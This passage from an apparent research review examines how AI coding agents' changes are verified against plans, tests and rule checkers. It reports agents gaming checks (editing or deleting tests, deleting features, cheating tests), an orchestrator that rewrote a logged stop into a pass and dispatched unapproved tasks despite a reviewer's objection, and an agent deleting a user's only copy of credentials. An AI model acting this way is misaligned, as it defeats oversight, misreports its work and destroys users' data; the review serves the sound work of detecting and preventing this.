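| Parallel, no control | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 21 of 90 (23.3%) | 0 of 90 |
| Static Claim Plane | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 45 of 90 (50.0%) | 87 of 90 |
| Dynamic Claim Plane | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 20 of 90 (22.2%) | 36 of 90 |
| Always taking turns | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 45 of 90 (50.0%) | 90 of 90 |

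In the six-pair trial, the dynamic policy made seven successful promotions and blocked two undeclared edits. Nikolaev ran each pair only once per policy, and he gave the agents starting information based on where the known solutions changed the code, so they had to search less than in real work. He drew no comparison from the results, and the table shows why. Static Claim Plane passed two more pairs than the simplest policy even though both made every pair of agents take turns, and chance could easily account for that difference.

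For the follow-up, Nikolaev ran 30 pairs with three random seeds each under all four policies, or 360 runs in total. One model wrote the plans once, and a second model wrote the code from those same plans in every run. Under Static Claim Plane, 26.7 percentage points more runs passed than under uncontrolled parallel work (95% interval 9.6 to 60.0). The whole gain came from pairs that the benchmark labels as conflicting, where 27 of 45 runs passed, compared with 3 of 45 under uncontrolled work. On the pairs without a conflict, 18 of 45 runs passed under each policy. Static Claim Plane therefore helped by making agents take turns, and a plain queue did just as well.

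The dynamic policy's failure matters more for two-stage verification, which often involves only one agent. In 46 of the 90 dynamic runs, the run ended when the agent tried an edit that its plan didn't cover. Of those edits, 45 were in files that the plan mentioned but outside the permitted lines, with 15 within ten lines of a permitted range and 30 further away. The experiment doesn't show how many of the blocked edits the tasks needed. On the pairs without a conflict, though, only 5 of 45 runs passed under the dynamic policy, so it probably stopped much useful work.

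In these runs, agents had no way to request an amendment in Claim Plane, and Nikolaev mainly blames the failure on this and the narrow line ranges. His proposed next version would sort unexpected edits by type, such as a small local addition, a newly discovered dependency or an unauthorised action, and handle each type differently. The results come from only seven tasks in three Python projects, with one model for planning and one for coding. Still, they are a good argument for declaring whole files in most cases, and for building the amendment route before enabling a blocking check.

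### Block checks that an agent ran on itself

Abdo and Brom give the most detailed account of conformance checks in everyday use. Nearly every control in the workflow they describe is an instruction. An orchestrator agent gives a separate executor agent each task and a list of the files it may change. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compares the files' sizes and modification times with those from the start of the round. If it finds an undeclared change, it is instructed to stop.

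The logs contain 247 of these checks across nine features in seven projects. The orchestrator flagged 11 and stopped in four cases because of the check.

| Origin of the flagged change | Checks flagged | Rounds stopped by the check |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud-sync program altered or added files | 6 | 3 |
| The orchestrator edited files outside any task, mostly at the authors' request | 3 | 0 |
| A verification command rebuilt files that its task had not listed | 1 | 0 |
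| The executor ran a syntax check on its own initiative, which left cache files behind | 1 | 1 |

Only one of the 11 flagged changes came from an executor exceeding its task. Most of the alarms came from the sync program. In one case, it had changed only the modification times of two scripts, whose sizes stayed the same. Abdo and Brom suggest comparing content hashes, so that a new timestamp alone would not raise an alarm, and keeping a list of outside programs known to write to the folder. They have not tested either idea.

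The low count also depends on the orchestrator's own judgement. When Abdo and Brom read all the entries, they found more undeclared changes that the orchestrator had recorded as clean. It had deleted sync files without asking, regenerated some results outside any task, and moved files left over from tests. Abdo and Brom had also edited a book chapter online while a task that declared the same chapter was running, and the cumulative comparison missed the edit. At least three times, the orchestrator took a new baseline after changes outside the tasks, so later checks treated those changes as part of the starting state.

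In one project, the orchestrator logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the original entry survived, but the next block was checked four minutes later without any message from the authors. The flagged change stemmed from a vague reply the authors had sent about some figures. The orchestrator took the reply as consent and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewer agent reported that nobody had approved them, but the orchestrator still edited the tasks and sent them out within two minutes.

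Abdo and Brom gave examples of the changes recorded as clean but did not count them, because it is debatable whether a change they had authorised counts as undeclared. The figure of 11 is best read as a minimum. Nobody can recompute the individual checks, because the logs preserve the state of the folder only for whole rounds. The study also has no control condition without the file lists or the checks, so although the executors mostly kept to their files, they might have done so anyway. In the logs, the orchestrator usually continued when it could decide whether to stop, which is a reason to have an ordinary program make the comparison and decide instead.

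### Checks that need interpretation

Some parts of a plan, such as "existing logins keep working", have no counterpart in a list of operations. The same is true of an agent's explanation of what it is doing.

*EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an automated comparison can check an agent's explanations of its actions. The system makes an agent give a type and a reason for each command before running it. It then hashes the files before and after the command and keeps the record where the agent can't edit it. If an agent declares a command read-only and a file changes, the hashes prove the declaration false. The study gave two models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Agents cheated in 49 of the 400 completed runs. The system proved a false declaration in three, while two people who read the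 stated reasons found the cheating openly described in 44. Most of the cheating used the file-editing tool, where the system assigned the type itself and the agent made no claim that could be false.

A second model can compare many changes with their plans. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, built this check into a workflow that recreated ten Linux programs from their manuals. An agent that had not written the code started with a clean context, read the source, ran the program, and compared it with the manual, a feature checklist and the design. It then accepted the program, sent it back for repair, or asked a person to settle an ambiguity in the specification.

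The audits found many real defects but also missed serious ones. Four rounds did not catch a missing option in grep, a text-search program. Four rounds on less, which displays text a page at a time, did not catch eleven options that the code accepted but never used. The new version of make, a tool for building software, went through more than 20 rounds, but when the researchers tried it on the Linux kernel and other real software, they found that it could build little beyond a simple C program. Smaller programs generally needed only a few rounds, so an audit of one modest change may be more dependable than an audit of a whole program.

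Auditors also report problems that don't exist. In one audit of grep, the auditor claimed that the program should reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines, although the manual defines a negative limit as "unlimited". An agent made the change, and the next audit reversed it. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) showed models correct solutions to short programming tasks and asked whether each solution met its description. The models rejected some of them. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found the same tendency, which got worse when the prompt asked for an explanation and a proposed correction. This complicates two-stage verification, because a reviewer would want that explanation.

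Newer models show a related problem. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked three of them to review and fix pull requests that were already correct. Working alone, Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 16 of 25 runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Fable 5.1 did so in 20 and deleted the feature in the other five. When the models also had a rule checker, which reported nothing to fix, they left the code unchanged in all 75 runs. The test used only five correct pull requests, and the instruction to "fix" them may have prompted edits. Still, the results suggest running the rule checker first and giving the model its output.

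A reviewer's fresh context also needs to be protected from claims about the work. Abdo and Brom's workflow was supposed to send its reviewer only the location and type of a document, but 39 of the 81 prompts they recovered also contained text from the orchestrator, including claims that it had fixed earlier problems. Using a program to assemble the prompt would prevent this. Grabowski's reviewer model works in a separate call, without the author's account of the work. It can object to a change that passed the mechanical checks, but it can't approve one that they blocked.

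## What does a pass in the automated stage establish?

A change that clears the automated stage has usually passed three kinds of check, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Check that passed | What follows | What could still be wrong in the invoice change |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the plan | the plan permits every edit in the diff, and no promised edit is missing | the code inside export/csv.py |
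| Acceptance tests | this revision gave the expected results for the inputs in the tests, in the environment where they ran | results for other inputs, or the expected results themselves |
| Repository rules | the checker found no violation of the rules that somebody encoded | anything that no rule covers, or that the checker misses |

None of the three checks tests the plan itself, so passing them doesn't show that the plan was sound. Fault B, the missing rule about whose invoices a customer may export, passes all three.

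### A conforming change that is wrong

Fault C, the rounding error, passes too. Suppose the company stores prices in whole cents and sells some items at half price. The plan requires the amounts in the file to match those on the invoice page, which rounds half a cent up. Half of 2.05 is 102.5 cents, so the page shows 1.03. The agent's code uses Python's built-in rounding function, which rounds an exact half to the nearest even number, and writes 1.02 to the file. Half of 2.03 is 101.5 cents, which both methods round to 1.02.

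The file is wrong for one in four whole-cent prices, but it passes the scope comparison. A test with an item at 2.00 or 2.03 also passes and executes every line of the calculation, so a coverage report would show the code as fully tested. A rule checker would flag the file only if the company had already banned that function in code that handles money.

### The oracle problem

A test at 2.05 would expose the fault, but only if its author knew that the answer should be 1.03. Software testers use the term "test oracle" for whatever determines whether an output is correct. Many systems have no oracle that is easy to consult, so the only way to know the right answer is to redo the system's work by hand or by careful judgement. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) summarises this as the oracle problem. In the invoice example, the invoice page can serve as the oracle,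 provided that the page is right. If the company had asked for a new kind of tax report, somebody would have had to calculate the expected figures.

Language models also make more mistakes in a test's expected output than in its input. *Nexus* (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, write tests from descriptions of programming tasks, then traced the cause of each incorrect test. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 88.9% of the errors were in the expected output and 11.1% were in the input.

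An agent can easily write a passing test for its own code by running the code, seeing that 2.05 produces 1.02, and making the test expect 1.02. Such a test can help detect later changes in behaviour, but it can't show whether the present behaviour is right.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much existing code influences the tests a model writes. Five models wrote ten solutions for each task in three collections of programming problems. For each task, the study kept at most one faulty solution, the one whose fault was hardest to expose with the collection's own tests. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code found about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. Asking the model to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

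Konstantinou and colleagues offer two explanations. A model's output depends on the text already in its context, so faulty code influences the tests it writes next. The same model is also likely to misread the task in the same way when writing the code and the tests. Writing the tests first removes only the influence of the code, and an agent that has misunderstood the rounding rule can still write the wrong amount into the test. Pandey's practice of confirming that new tests fail before implementation doesn't catch this error, because a test that wrongly expects 1.02 also fails when there is no export code.

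Wrong tests can do lasting damage. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted small faults in 145 merged pull requests from three scientific and data-analysis projects. They used only faults that the project's existing tests missed. A model then received the code before the change, the faulty code after it, and the diff, and wrote tests for the changed lines. The researchers ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code, so each test had four possible combinations of pass and fail.

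| | Passes on the correct code | Fails on the correct code |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes on the faulty code** | weak: can't tell the versions apart | fault-enforcing: treats the fault as correct |
| **Fails on the faulty code** | fault-revealing: detects the fault | invalid: wrong about both versions |

Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests were fault-enforcing and only 2.4% to 4.8% were fault-revealing. Most of the rest gave no useful signal. Test generators normally keep only the tests that pass on the code they are given, so they would have discarded the fault-revealing ones. Charoosaei and colleagues kept those tests to count them.

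The test that expects 1.02 is fault-enforcing. It looks harmless until a programmer corrects the rounding. Then the test fails, and a good repair looks like a new bug. When Charoosaei and colleagues followed such tests through later pull requests, 83% to 91% still enforced their fault at the end. These figures are for code with a fault that the project's tests had already missed, and the planted faults were small mechanical alterations, so the rates for ordinary changes could be quite different.

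One precaution is to have a separate model check the agent's work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to a coding agent, using seven models. In some designs, the agent had to recheck its own work before finishing. In others, a separate model, the critic, started with a fresh context, inspected the result, ran its own checks and sent its findings back to the agent. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the critic raised the average success rate by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points, while the final self-checks raised it by 0.7 to 6.0. The critic also added less to the cost than the self-checks that rejected the agent's first attempt to finish. However, the critic was always a different model from the agent, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the fresh context and how much from the different model.

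A person could read the tests, but this helps only if they notice a wrong expected value. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) found that programmers judge such assertions poorly and are too confident in their judgments. A safer approach is to ask the requester for a few worked examples before the agent starts, such as an invoice with the exact amounts that should appear in the file.

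### Edits to tests, build scripts and checkers

A pass shows that the code satisfies the tests in their current form. If the same diff changes the tests, the build script that selects which tests run, or a checker's settings, the agent may have passed by making the checks easier. *Fixed or Deleted?* cites earlier reports of agents that deleted or edited failing tests, or wrote the expected outputs directly into the code.

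The scope comparison gives little protection here because plans routinely include test files. Permission to edit tests/test_invoices.py covers deleting an assertion as well as adding one. Test files therefore need their own rule in addition to the file list.

Locking the tests while the agent writes the code, as Hartman's Consort does, prevents the simplest kind of cheating, which is editing the tests so that they pass. A permanent ban on editing tests would go too far, because some requests change what the software should do and make old tests wrong, and anyone who repairs Fault C has to replace the test that expects 1.02. A workable rule would let the agent add tests freely but send every deleted, skipped or altered test to a person, with the old and new versions side by side. The automated stage would also run the tests from the base commit against the new code and report which ones fail.

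Build scripts and checker settings need more caution, since one edit can switch off hundreds of checks. The automated stage should use the accepted version of these files and ignore any version in the diff. If the agent needs to change them, it can submit a separate change for a person to approve first.

None of this helps with tests/test_csv.py, which is new and has no earlier version to compare with. If its tests are weak or wrong, someone has to notice that by reading them.

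### Tests that pass work a maintainer would refuse

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with human judgement of the same patches. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tests came from the original developers, and the agent couldn't see them. Its solutions passed all the tests for a task 38% of the time. METR's researchers then examined 15 solutions in detail and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood, including the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, most had problems with documentation or formatting, and one had a fault in its main functionality. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing solution, on tasks that had taken the original developers an average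 of 1.3 hours.

That was a small study of a single model, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. METR (2026) addressed both weaknesses. It took patches by five models for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects with hidden tests for each. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 of these patches, 265 of which had passed the tests, without being told whether a person or an AI system had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had in fact merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree about good work too, so METR divided every acceptance rate by that figure:

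$$
\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share of patches that maintainers accept}}{0.68}
$$

A model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50% on the adjusted scale. On that scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for disagreement among reviewers.

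The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, so faulty code had passed the tests. They rejected others for poor code quality, which the tests were not meant to measure. The agents could not respond to comments, as a human contributor would, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better. However, people had written the tests for these specific problems and hidden them from the agents, so passing them is stronger evidence than passing tests an agent writes for its own plan.

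### Tests that reject correct work

A failed test isn't proof of faulty code either. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from the same benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious defects in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of cases:

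- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5%)** required details of one particular solution. One imported a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned. A correct solution that used another name failed immediately.
- **Tests that were too wide (18.8%)** checked behaviour that nobody had asked for. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
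- **Other defects (5.1%)** fitted neither group.

OpenAI audited problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even if every unaudited problem is sound, the defective ones make up about 16% of all 500. METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found a valid one for only one of the 27 issues involved. That sample was much smaller and did not single out the hardest problems.

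OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions, while others check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers who reviewed the tasks said inadequate test coverage was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark.

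Narrow tests do less harm in two-stage verification than in a benchmark, because the agent can usually read them. If tests/test_csv.py imports a function named build_csv, the agent will use that name. Wide tests are a bigger problem. If the test file also checks for a PDF download that nobody requested, the agent will probably build one to pass the test, and the extra feature may fit within the declared files. So when a test fails, the agent shouldn't be free to assume the code is wrong or to decide on its own that the test is wrong.

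### Working code that breaks the rules

Most projects also have rules that functional tests don't cover. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) turned the written guidelines of 12 open-source projects into 823 automated checks, which they call SWE-CC. They then ran four models, each in two agent programs, on 500 tasks based on SWE-bench Verified. The agents received links to the guidelines and an instruction to read them.

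Agents broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. Even in runs where the code passed the project's tests, an agent broke 7.7 of 22.6 applicable rules on average. Some violations were minor. For example, Django, a web framework, requires a particular form of assertion for true-or-false values, and one agent used a different form that worked just as well. Other violations concerned accountability. Agents followed the rules about AI-assisted contributions, such as disclosing the use of AI, only 15% to 21% of the time.

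In 71% of runs, the agent never tried to open the guidelines. Putting all the rules in a local file raised compliance by about nine points, but around a third of the rules were still broken. Teams should therefore encode the rules they care about as automated checks where possible.

Such a check needs the right evidence. About half of the violations in the successful runs concerned how the agent worked, such as committing without first running the tests, and a program that reads only the diff can't detect them. That lapse matters less here because the automated stage runs the tests itself. Encoding a written rule as a check also loses some of the rule's meaning. Two engineers who inspected 150 of the SWE-CC checks accepted 87.2% of them, and Dang and colleagues classify 64% of all the checks as approximations of the written rule.

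*Fixed or Deleted?* gives a more direct measure of how far to trust a clean report. The study planted 31 rule violations in 25 pull requests and had three models try to repair them. A commercial rule checker and a separately written scoring program then judged whether each violation was gone. Their verdicts agreed in 94.8% of 748 runs. Since each tool reported the violation gone in about 80% of runs, they would have agreed about 68% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

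$$
\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.948 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.84
$$

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. In 24 runs, about 4% of those it cleared, the checker reported the violation gone but the scorer did not. Gaps in two of the checker's rules caused 14 of these errors. In 15 other runs, only the scorer reported the violation gone. The study's author works for the company that sells the checker, and the same team built both tools. As the paper acknowledges, their agreement therefore shows that the tools are consistent with each other, but not that either is correct.

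One of the missed violations shows that a gap in a checker can make an agent's repair less complete. A pull request had added a required argument to a shared function without updating the four calls to it. The checker reported only one of those calls. In four of five runs, the smallest model fixed that call and stopped, leaving the other three broken. Without the checker, the same model had fixed the whole problem in every run.

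A verdict can also be correct when the repair is bad, because deleting a feature removes any violation inside it. With the checker's test for deleted files switched off, the three models removed the new feature in 19, 29 and 17 of 125 runs each. With the test on, the figures fell to 7, 2 and 0. Of 851 repairs that the scorer had accepted, 50 did not compile, 21 kept the file but dropped the behaviour that the pull request had added, and 4 contained only placeholder code.

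Comparing the diff with the plan would catch some of this. If the invoice agent deleted export/csv.py to satisfy a rule, the comparison would show that a file required by the plan was missing. But if the agent kept the file and emptied its main function, only a build or a test of the download would reveal the problem.

### Mutation testing, properties and proofs

Three techniques can make a pass more informative. They all need somebody to state correctly what the code should do.

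**Mutation testing** measures how sensitive a set of tests is. A tool makes small changes to the code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and runs the tests on each altered version, or mutant. If a test fails, it has killed the mutant. The score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, leaving out those that behave exactly like the original:

$$
\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}
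$$

No program can identify every equivalent mutant, so in practice the score is an estimate.

Suppose the only test of the invoice export uses an item at 2.00. A mutant that always rounds up also gives 1.00 and survives, which shows that no test involves half a cent. The agent then adds a test at 2.05. If the agent copies the expected value from its own code, the new test expects 1.02, the mutant produces 1.03, and the test kills it. The mutation score rises, but a correct fix for Fault C would now fail the new test. Mutation testing assumes that the starting code is correct and measures how well the tests detect departures from it.

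**Property-based testing** replaces individual expected values with a general statement, or property, such as "every amount in the file equals the amount on the invoice page". A tool generates many inputs and looks for one that makes the property false. Fault C affects a quarter of half-price amounts, so the chance that 100 random ones would all miss it is $0.75^{100}$, less than one in a trillion. A weaker property, such as "every amount has two decimal places", would pass on all 100. The stronger property would also pass if the invoice page used the same faulty calculation.

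**Formal proof**, the most thorough kind of conformance check, covers every permitted input. Let *x* be the full price in cents and *e* the exported half price. The company's rounding rule is:

$$
e = \left\lfloor \frac{x + 1}{2} \right\rfloor
$$

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. For *x* = 205, the rule gives 103. The agent's code gives 102, so no valid proof that it follows the rule can exist. But suppose the agent had written the specification itself and chosen a condition that sounds just as reasonable, that the exported amount is never more than half a cent from the exact one:

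$$
\left| e - \frac{x}{2} \right| \le \frac{1}{2}
$$

Both 102 and 103 are half a cent from 102.5. The faulty code provably satisfies this condition for every price. Only a reader who knows how the company rounds could reject the specification.

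## How closely do agents follow the plans they declare?

Comparing the plan's file list with the diff shows where an agent edited, but a person who reads the plan instead of the diff also relies on the plan for what the agent did and why. Suppose the invoice plan says the agent will reuse the invoice page's calculation and then check that the exported amounts match the page. If the agent writes a new calculation in export/csv.py and skips the check, all its edits are still in declared files, but the reader would wrongly believe that the agent had ruled out the rounding error (Fault C).

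An agent can depart from its plan by skipping or reordering steps, by acting outside its authorised scope, or by describing the finished change inaccurately. Researchers have measured these departures separately, on different agents and tasks, so their results don't give a single rate of faithfulness.

### Agents that receive a plan

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 recorded runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model work on a repository. SWE-agent's standard plan for fixing a bug has four phases: read the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. The plan is in the model's instructions, but nothing enforces it.

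A program assigned each action in a run to a phase. Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan and *A* the set of phases in the run, including any that the plan doesn't mention. Let *L* be the largest number of planned phases whose first appearances are in the planned order. The three measures are:

$$
\text{phase} = \frac{|\Phi \cap A|}{|\Phi|} \qquad
\text{order} = \frac{L}{|\Phi|} \qquad
\text{fidelity} = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup A|}
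$$

The phase score falls when the agent skips a phase, and the fidelity score falls when it adds one. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the phase, order and fidelity scores. If an agent reads the code, patches it and submits without any tests, it scores 0.5 for phases, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, which gives 0.63 overall.

These scores measure the kinds of activity an agent performs. Running a useless new test after the patch counts as validation, and the standard plan doesn't name any files or design decisions. So an agent could score 1 and still ignore everything specific in a plan like the one for the invoice export.

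Liu and colleagues ran four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) under eight versions of the plan. The table gives the effect on 497 problems from SWE-bench Verified.

| Plan setting | Effect on the number of problems solved |
|---|---|
| Standard plan | the baseline |
| No plan | fell for all four models |
| No reproduction phase | fell for all four models |
| No validation phase | fell sharply for GPT-5 mini, slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
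| Existing tests also run at the start and end | fell slightly for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, more for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary of changes before submission | changed little, except for a large fall for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch before reproduction | rose slightly for DeepSeek-V3, fell for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | rose for all four models |

DeepSeek-R1's results partly reflect a different problem. In several settings, it wrote commands in the wrong format until the run ended.

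The models departed from the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small covered the phases in order but added work of its own. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but often left phases out. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing the bug on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. When the plan told Devstral-small to patch before reproducing the bug, it often reproduced the bug first. When the plan was repeated, all four models solved more problems, but only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan has less influence as file contents and error messages fill the model's context.

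The link between compliance and success is weaker than the benefit of having a plan. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan significantly more closely on the problems they solved. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar difference and GPT-5 mini showed the opposite, but neither result was statistically significant. Problem difficulty probably explains GPT-5 mini's result, because it followed the plan most closely on the problems it was most likely to fail.

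Departing from the plan can also be right. Without a plan, each model solved between 11 and 34 problems that it failed with one, although much of this was chance. In the cases the researchers inspected, the agent following the plan wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug, then kept changing its patch to satisfy the test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The researchers warn that the model may have seen the solution in training. An agent that finds a faulty step should request an amendment to the plan, so that the reviewer learns of the change and the agent doesn't have to carry out the step.

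On SWE-bench Pro, which is harder and less likely to overlap with the models' training data, compliance was 13% lower on average. That comparison used only 31 problems.

### Agents that write their own plans

In two-stage verification, the agent usually writes the plan and adapts it to the task. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested how closely agents follow such plans on SWE-bench Verified and three benchmarks outside programming. A model first wrote a plan, then worked through the task one action at a time with the plan included as text.

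A program removed any plan steps that didn't call for an action and matched the rest with the recorded actions. A run counted as following its plan only if every remaining step appeared in the declared order, though the agent could take other actions in between. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench runs that met this standard.

| Model | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
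| DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4% | 33.4% | 25.6% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 23.5% | 47.9% | 22.3% | 13.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | 33.3% | 13.3% | 4.1% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% across three benchmarks, but that range leaves out the lowest SWE-bench result.

A run fails if the agent misses even one step, so the agents followed individual steps more often than these figures might suggest. An agent with an independent 76% chance of carrying out each step in order would follow about 25% of five-step plans and 15% of seven-step plans in full, which is close to DeepSeek-V4's rates. Longer plans may therefore fail mainly because they have more steps to miss.

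Judging whether a run followed its plan is also hard. Two people independently judged 100 runs on household tasks in a text-based simulation and agreed on 71, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.35. The program's agreement with each of them was about as weak, at 0.31 and 0.34. The researchers didn't repeat this test on coding runs, so the SWE-bench percentages are rough estimates.

They also built executors, ordinary programs that assign the plan's steps to the model in order. On SWE-bench, the most successful executor split the task into subgoals and gave each to a separate worker.

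| Model | Solved without a plan | Solved with the plan as text | Solved with this executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9% | 22.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.7% | 12.6% | 29.0% |

Including the plan as text made a clear difference for only one model, while the executor helped all three. Even so, the executor usually ran out of allotted actions long before finishing the plan. DeepSeek-V4's plans had 13.65 steps on average, but its runs completed an average of only 2.04, and just 0.5% of runs completed the whole plan. The agent could evidently fix a bug after doing a small part of its declared work, so a reviewer can't conclude from passing tests that it did the rest.

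Another executor revised the remaining plan after every step. In the SWE-bench runs that Oota and colleagues measured, it completed 100% of the planned steps. This is probably weak evidence of faithfulness, because an agent that keeps rewriting its plan can drop any step it doesn't carry out. A reviewer who approved the original plan would need to see what changed.

### Scores from model judges

A second model can read the plan and the record of the run and score how well they match. Oota and colleagues give instructions for such a judge, which scores from 0 to 3. The judge splits the plan into steps that call for an action and looks for evidence in the run that the agent completed each one. It must not count a step as complete just because the agent mentioned it or the task succeeded. A run that completes nearly all the important steps scores 3, and one that completes none scores 0. If the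 agent openly revised the plan, the judge scores the run against the revised version.

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang et al., 2025) compared a similar judge, Claude Sonnet 4, with human scorers on a test set of 59 runs in which agents researched questions on the web. One person scored each run and another checked the scores. When the two middle scores were merged into one level, the judge's scores matched the human scores in 86.4% of cases. The judge's scores were also fairly consistent across five repetitions.

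The judge did less well at finding individual errors. Human annotators had recorded 65 cases in which an agent departed from its plan, and the judge found 89.2% of them. But only 52.3% of the cases it flagged matched a recorded error. The true share of correct flags is probably higher, since the researchers noticed real errors that the annotators had missed.

The 86.4% agreement isn't directly comparable to the much weaker human agreement in the household tasks, because the two studies used different methods. Jia and colleagues had the second person check existing scores, which doesn't show how often two people would agree if they worked independently. They also couldn't test the judge on coding plans, because the coding runs in their data contained no explicit plans. They recommend using the plan judge where a person reviews every alarm. In two-stage verification, the judge could point the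 reviewer to steps that the agent may have skipped, but its alarms would be a poor basis for blocking a merge.

### Staying within the authorised scope

An agent can complete every planned step and then do more. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a user casually asks an agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth, .env.old, holds the only copy of a database address and an access key. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. The automated success check still passed because the two rubbish files were gone.

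The paper defines such an operation, *op*, as follows:

$$
\text{Overeager}(op) \equiv op \notin A \land \left( \Delta\Sigma^{\text{write}}_{op} \neq \varnothing \;\lor\; \Delta\Sigma^{\text{read}}_{op} \cap R_{\text{sensitive}} \neq \varnothing \right)
$$

Here, *A* is the set of actions that the request authorises, explicitly or by implication. An operation outside *A* is overeager if it changes anything or if it reads from a listed sensitive place, such as the folder that holds a user's login keys. Reading an ordinary file without being asked doesn't count. The hard part is deciding what a request like "clean this up" implies. A plan that lists the files to delete removes most of that uncertainty.

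Stating the limits in the request seems to help a great deal. Abdo and Brom cite a pilot study by Qu and colleagues with 76 pairs of harmless tasks, in which Claude Code ran the GLM-4.6 model. In one version of each task, the request ended with a statement of what the user had authorised and what was out of scope. The agent never acted outside the request in that version, but did so in 17.1% of runs without the statement (13 of 76 if each task ran once). Zero cases in 76 runs would still be compatible with a true rate of almost 4%.

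Qu and colleagues warn benchmark designers that a test that states the scope measures whether the agent stays within stated limits, while users often leave the agent to work out the limits itself. The result is encouraging for two-stage verification because the plan can state those limits. It also suggests that the file lists in Abdo and Brom's workflow helped somewhat. But the pilot tested one model, and because the limits were part of the request, it offers less assurance about an agent that read its plan many steps earlier.

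Results are worse when the constraints go beyond scope. Abdo and Brom also report figures from the *ANCHOR* benchmark, whose constraints cover which parts of the code an agent may modify, the order of its work, validation, tool use, and reporting. The best system met 70.1% of individual constraints, but only 19.0% of tasks met every one. Even a fairly good rate per constraint leaves few fully compliant tasks, since an agent with a 70.1% chance of meeting each of five independent constraints would meet all five only 17% of the time. The overall rates don't show how often agents broke the limits on modification, so they don't contradict the pilot.

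Agents can also follow written text too closely. Abdo and Brom cite a study of 320 runs in which the project's instruction file no longer matched its code. When nothing corrected the file, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed it instead of the code. An agent might follow an outdated plan just as closely, which is another reason to record the base commit.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collects 44 real cases in which agents went beyond their instructions, even though neither the user nor the agent had harmful aims. The cases come from news reports, online forums, policy documents and research. They show that the problem occurs outside laboratories, but not how often, because the paper includes only cases where it occurred. The paper treats exceeding the assigned scope as a harm in itself because it damages the user's ability to delegate. By that standard, the undeclared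 edit to auth/session.py (Fault A) would be a fault even if it were a useful cleanup.

### Descriptions that don't match the code
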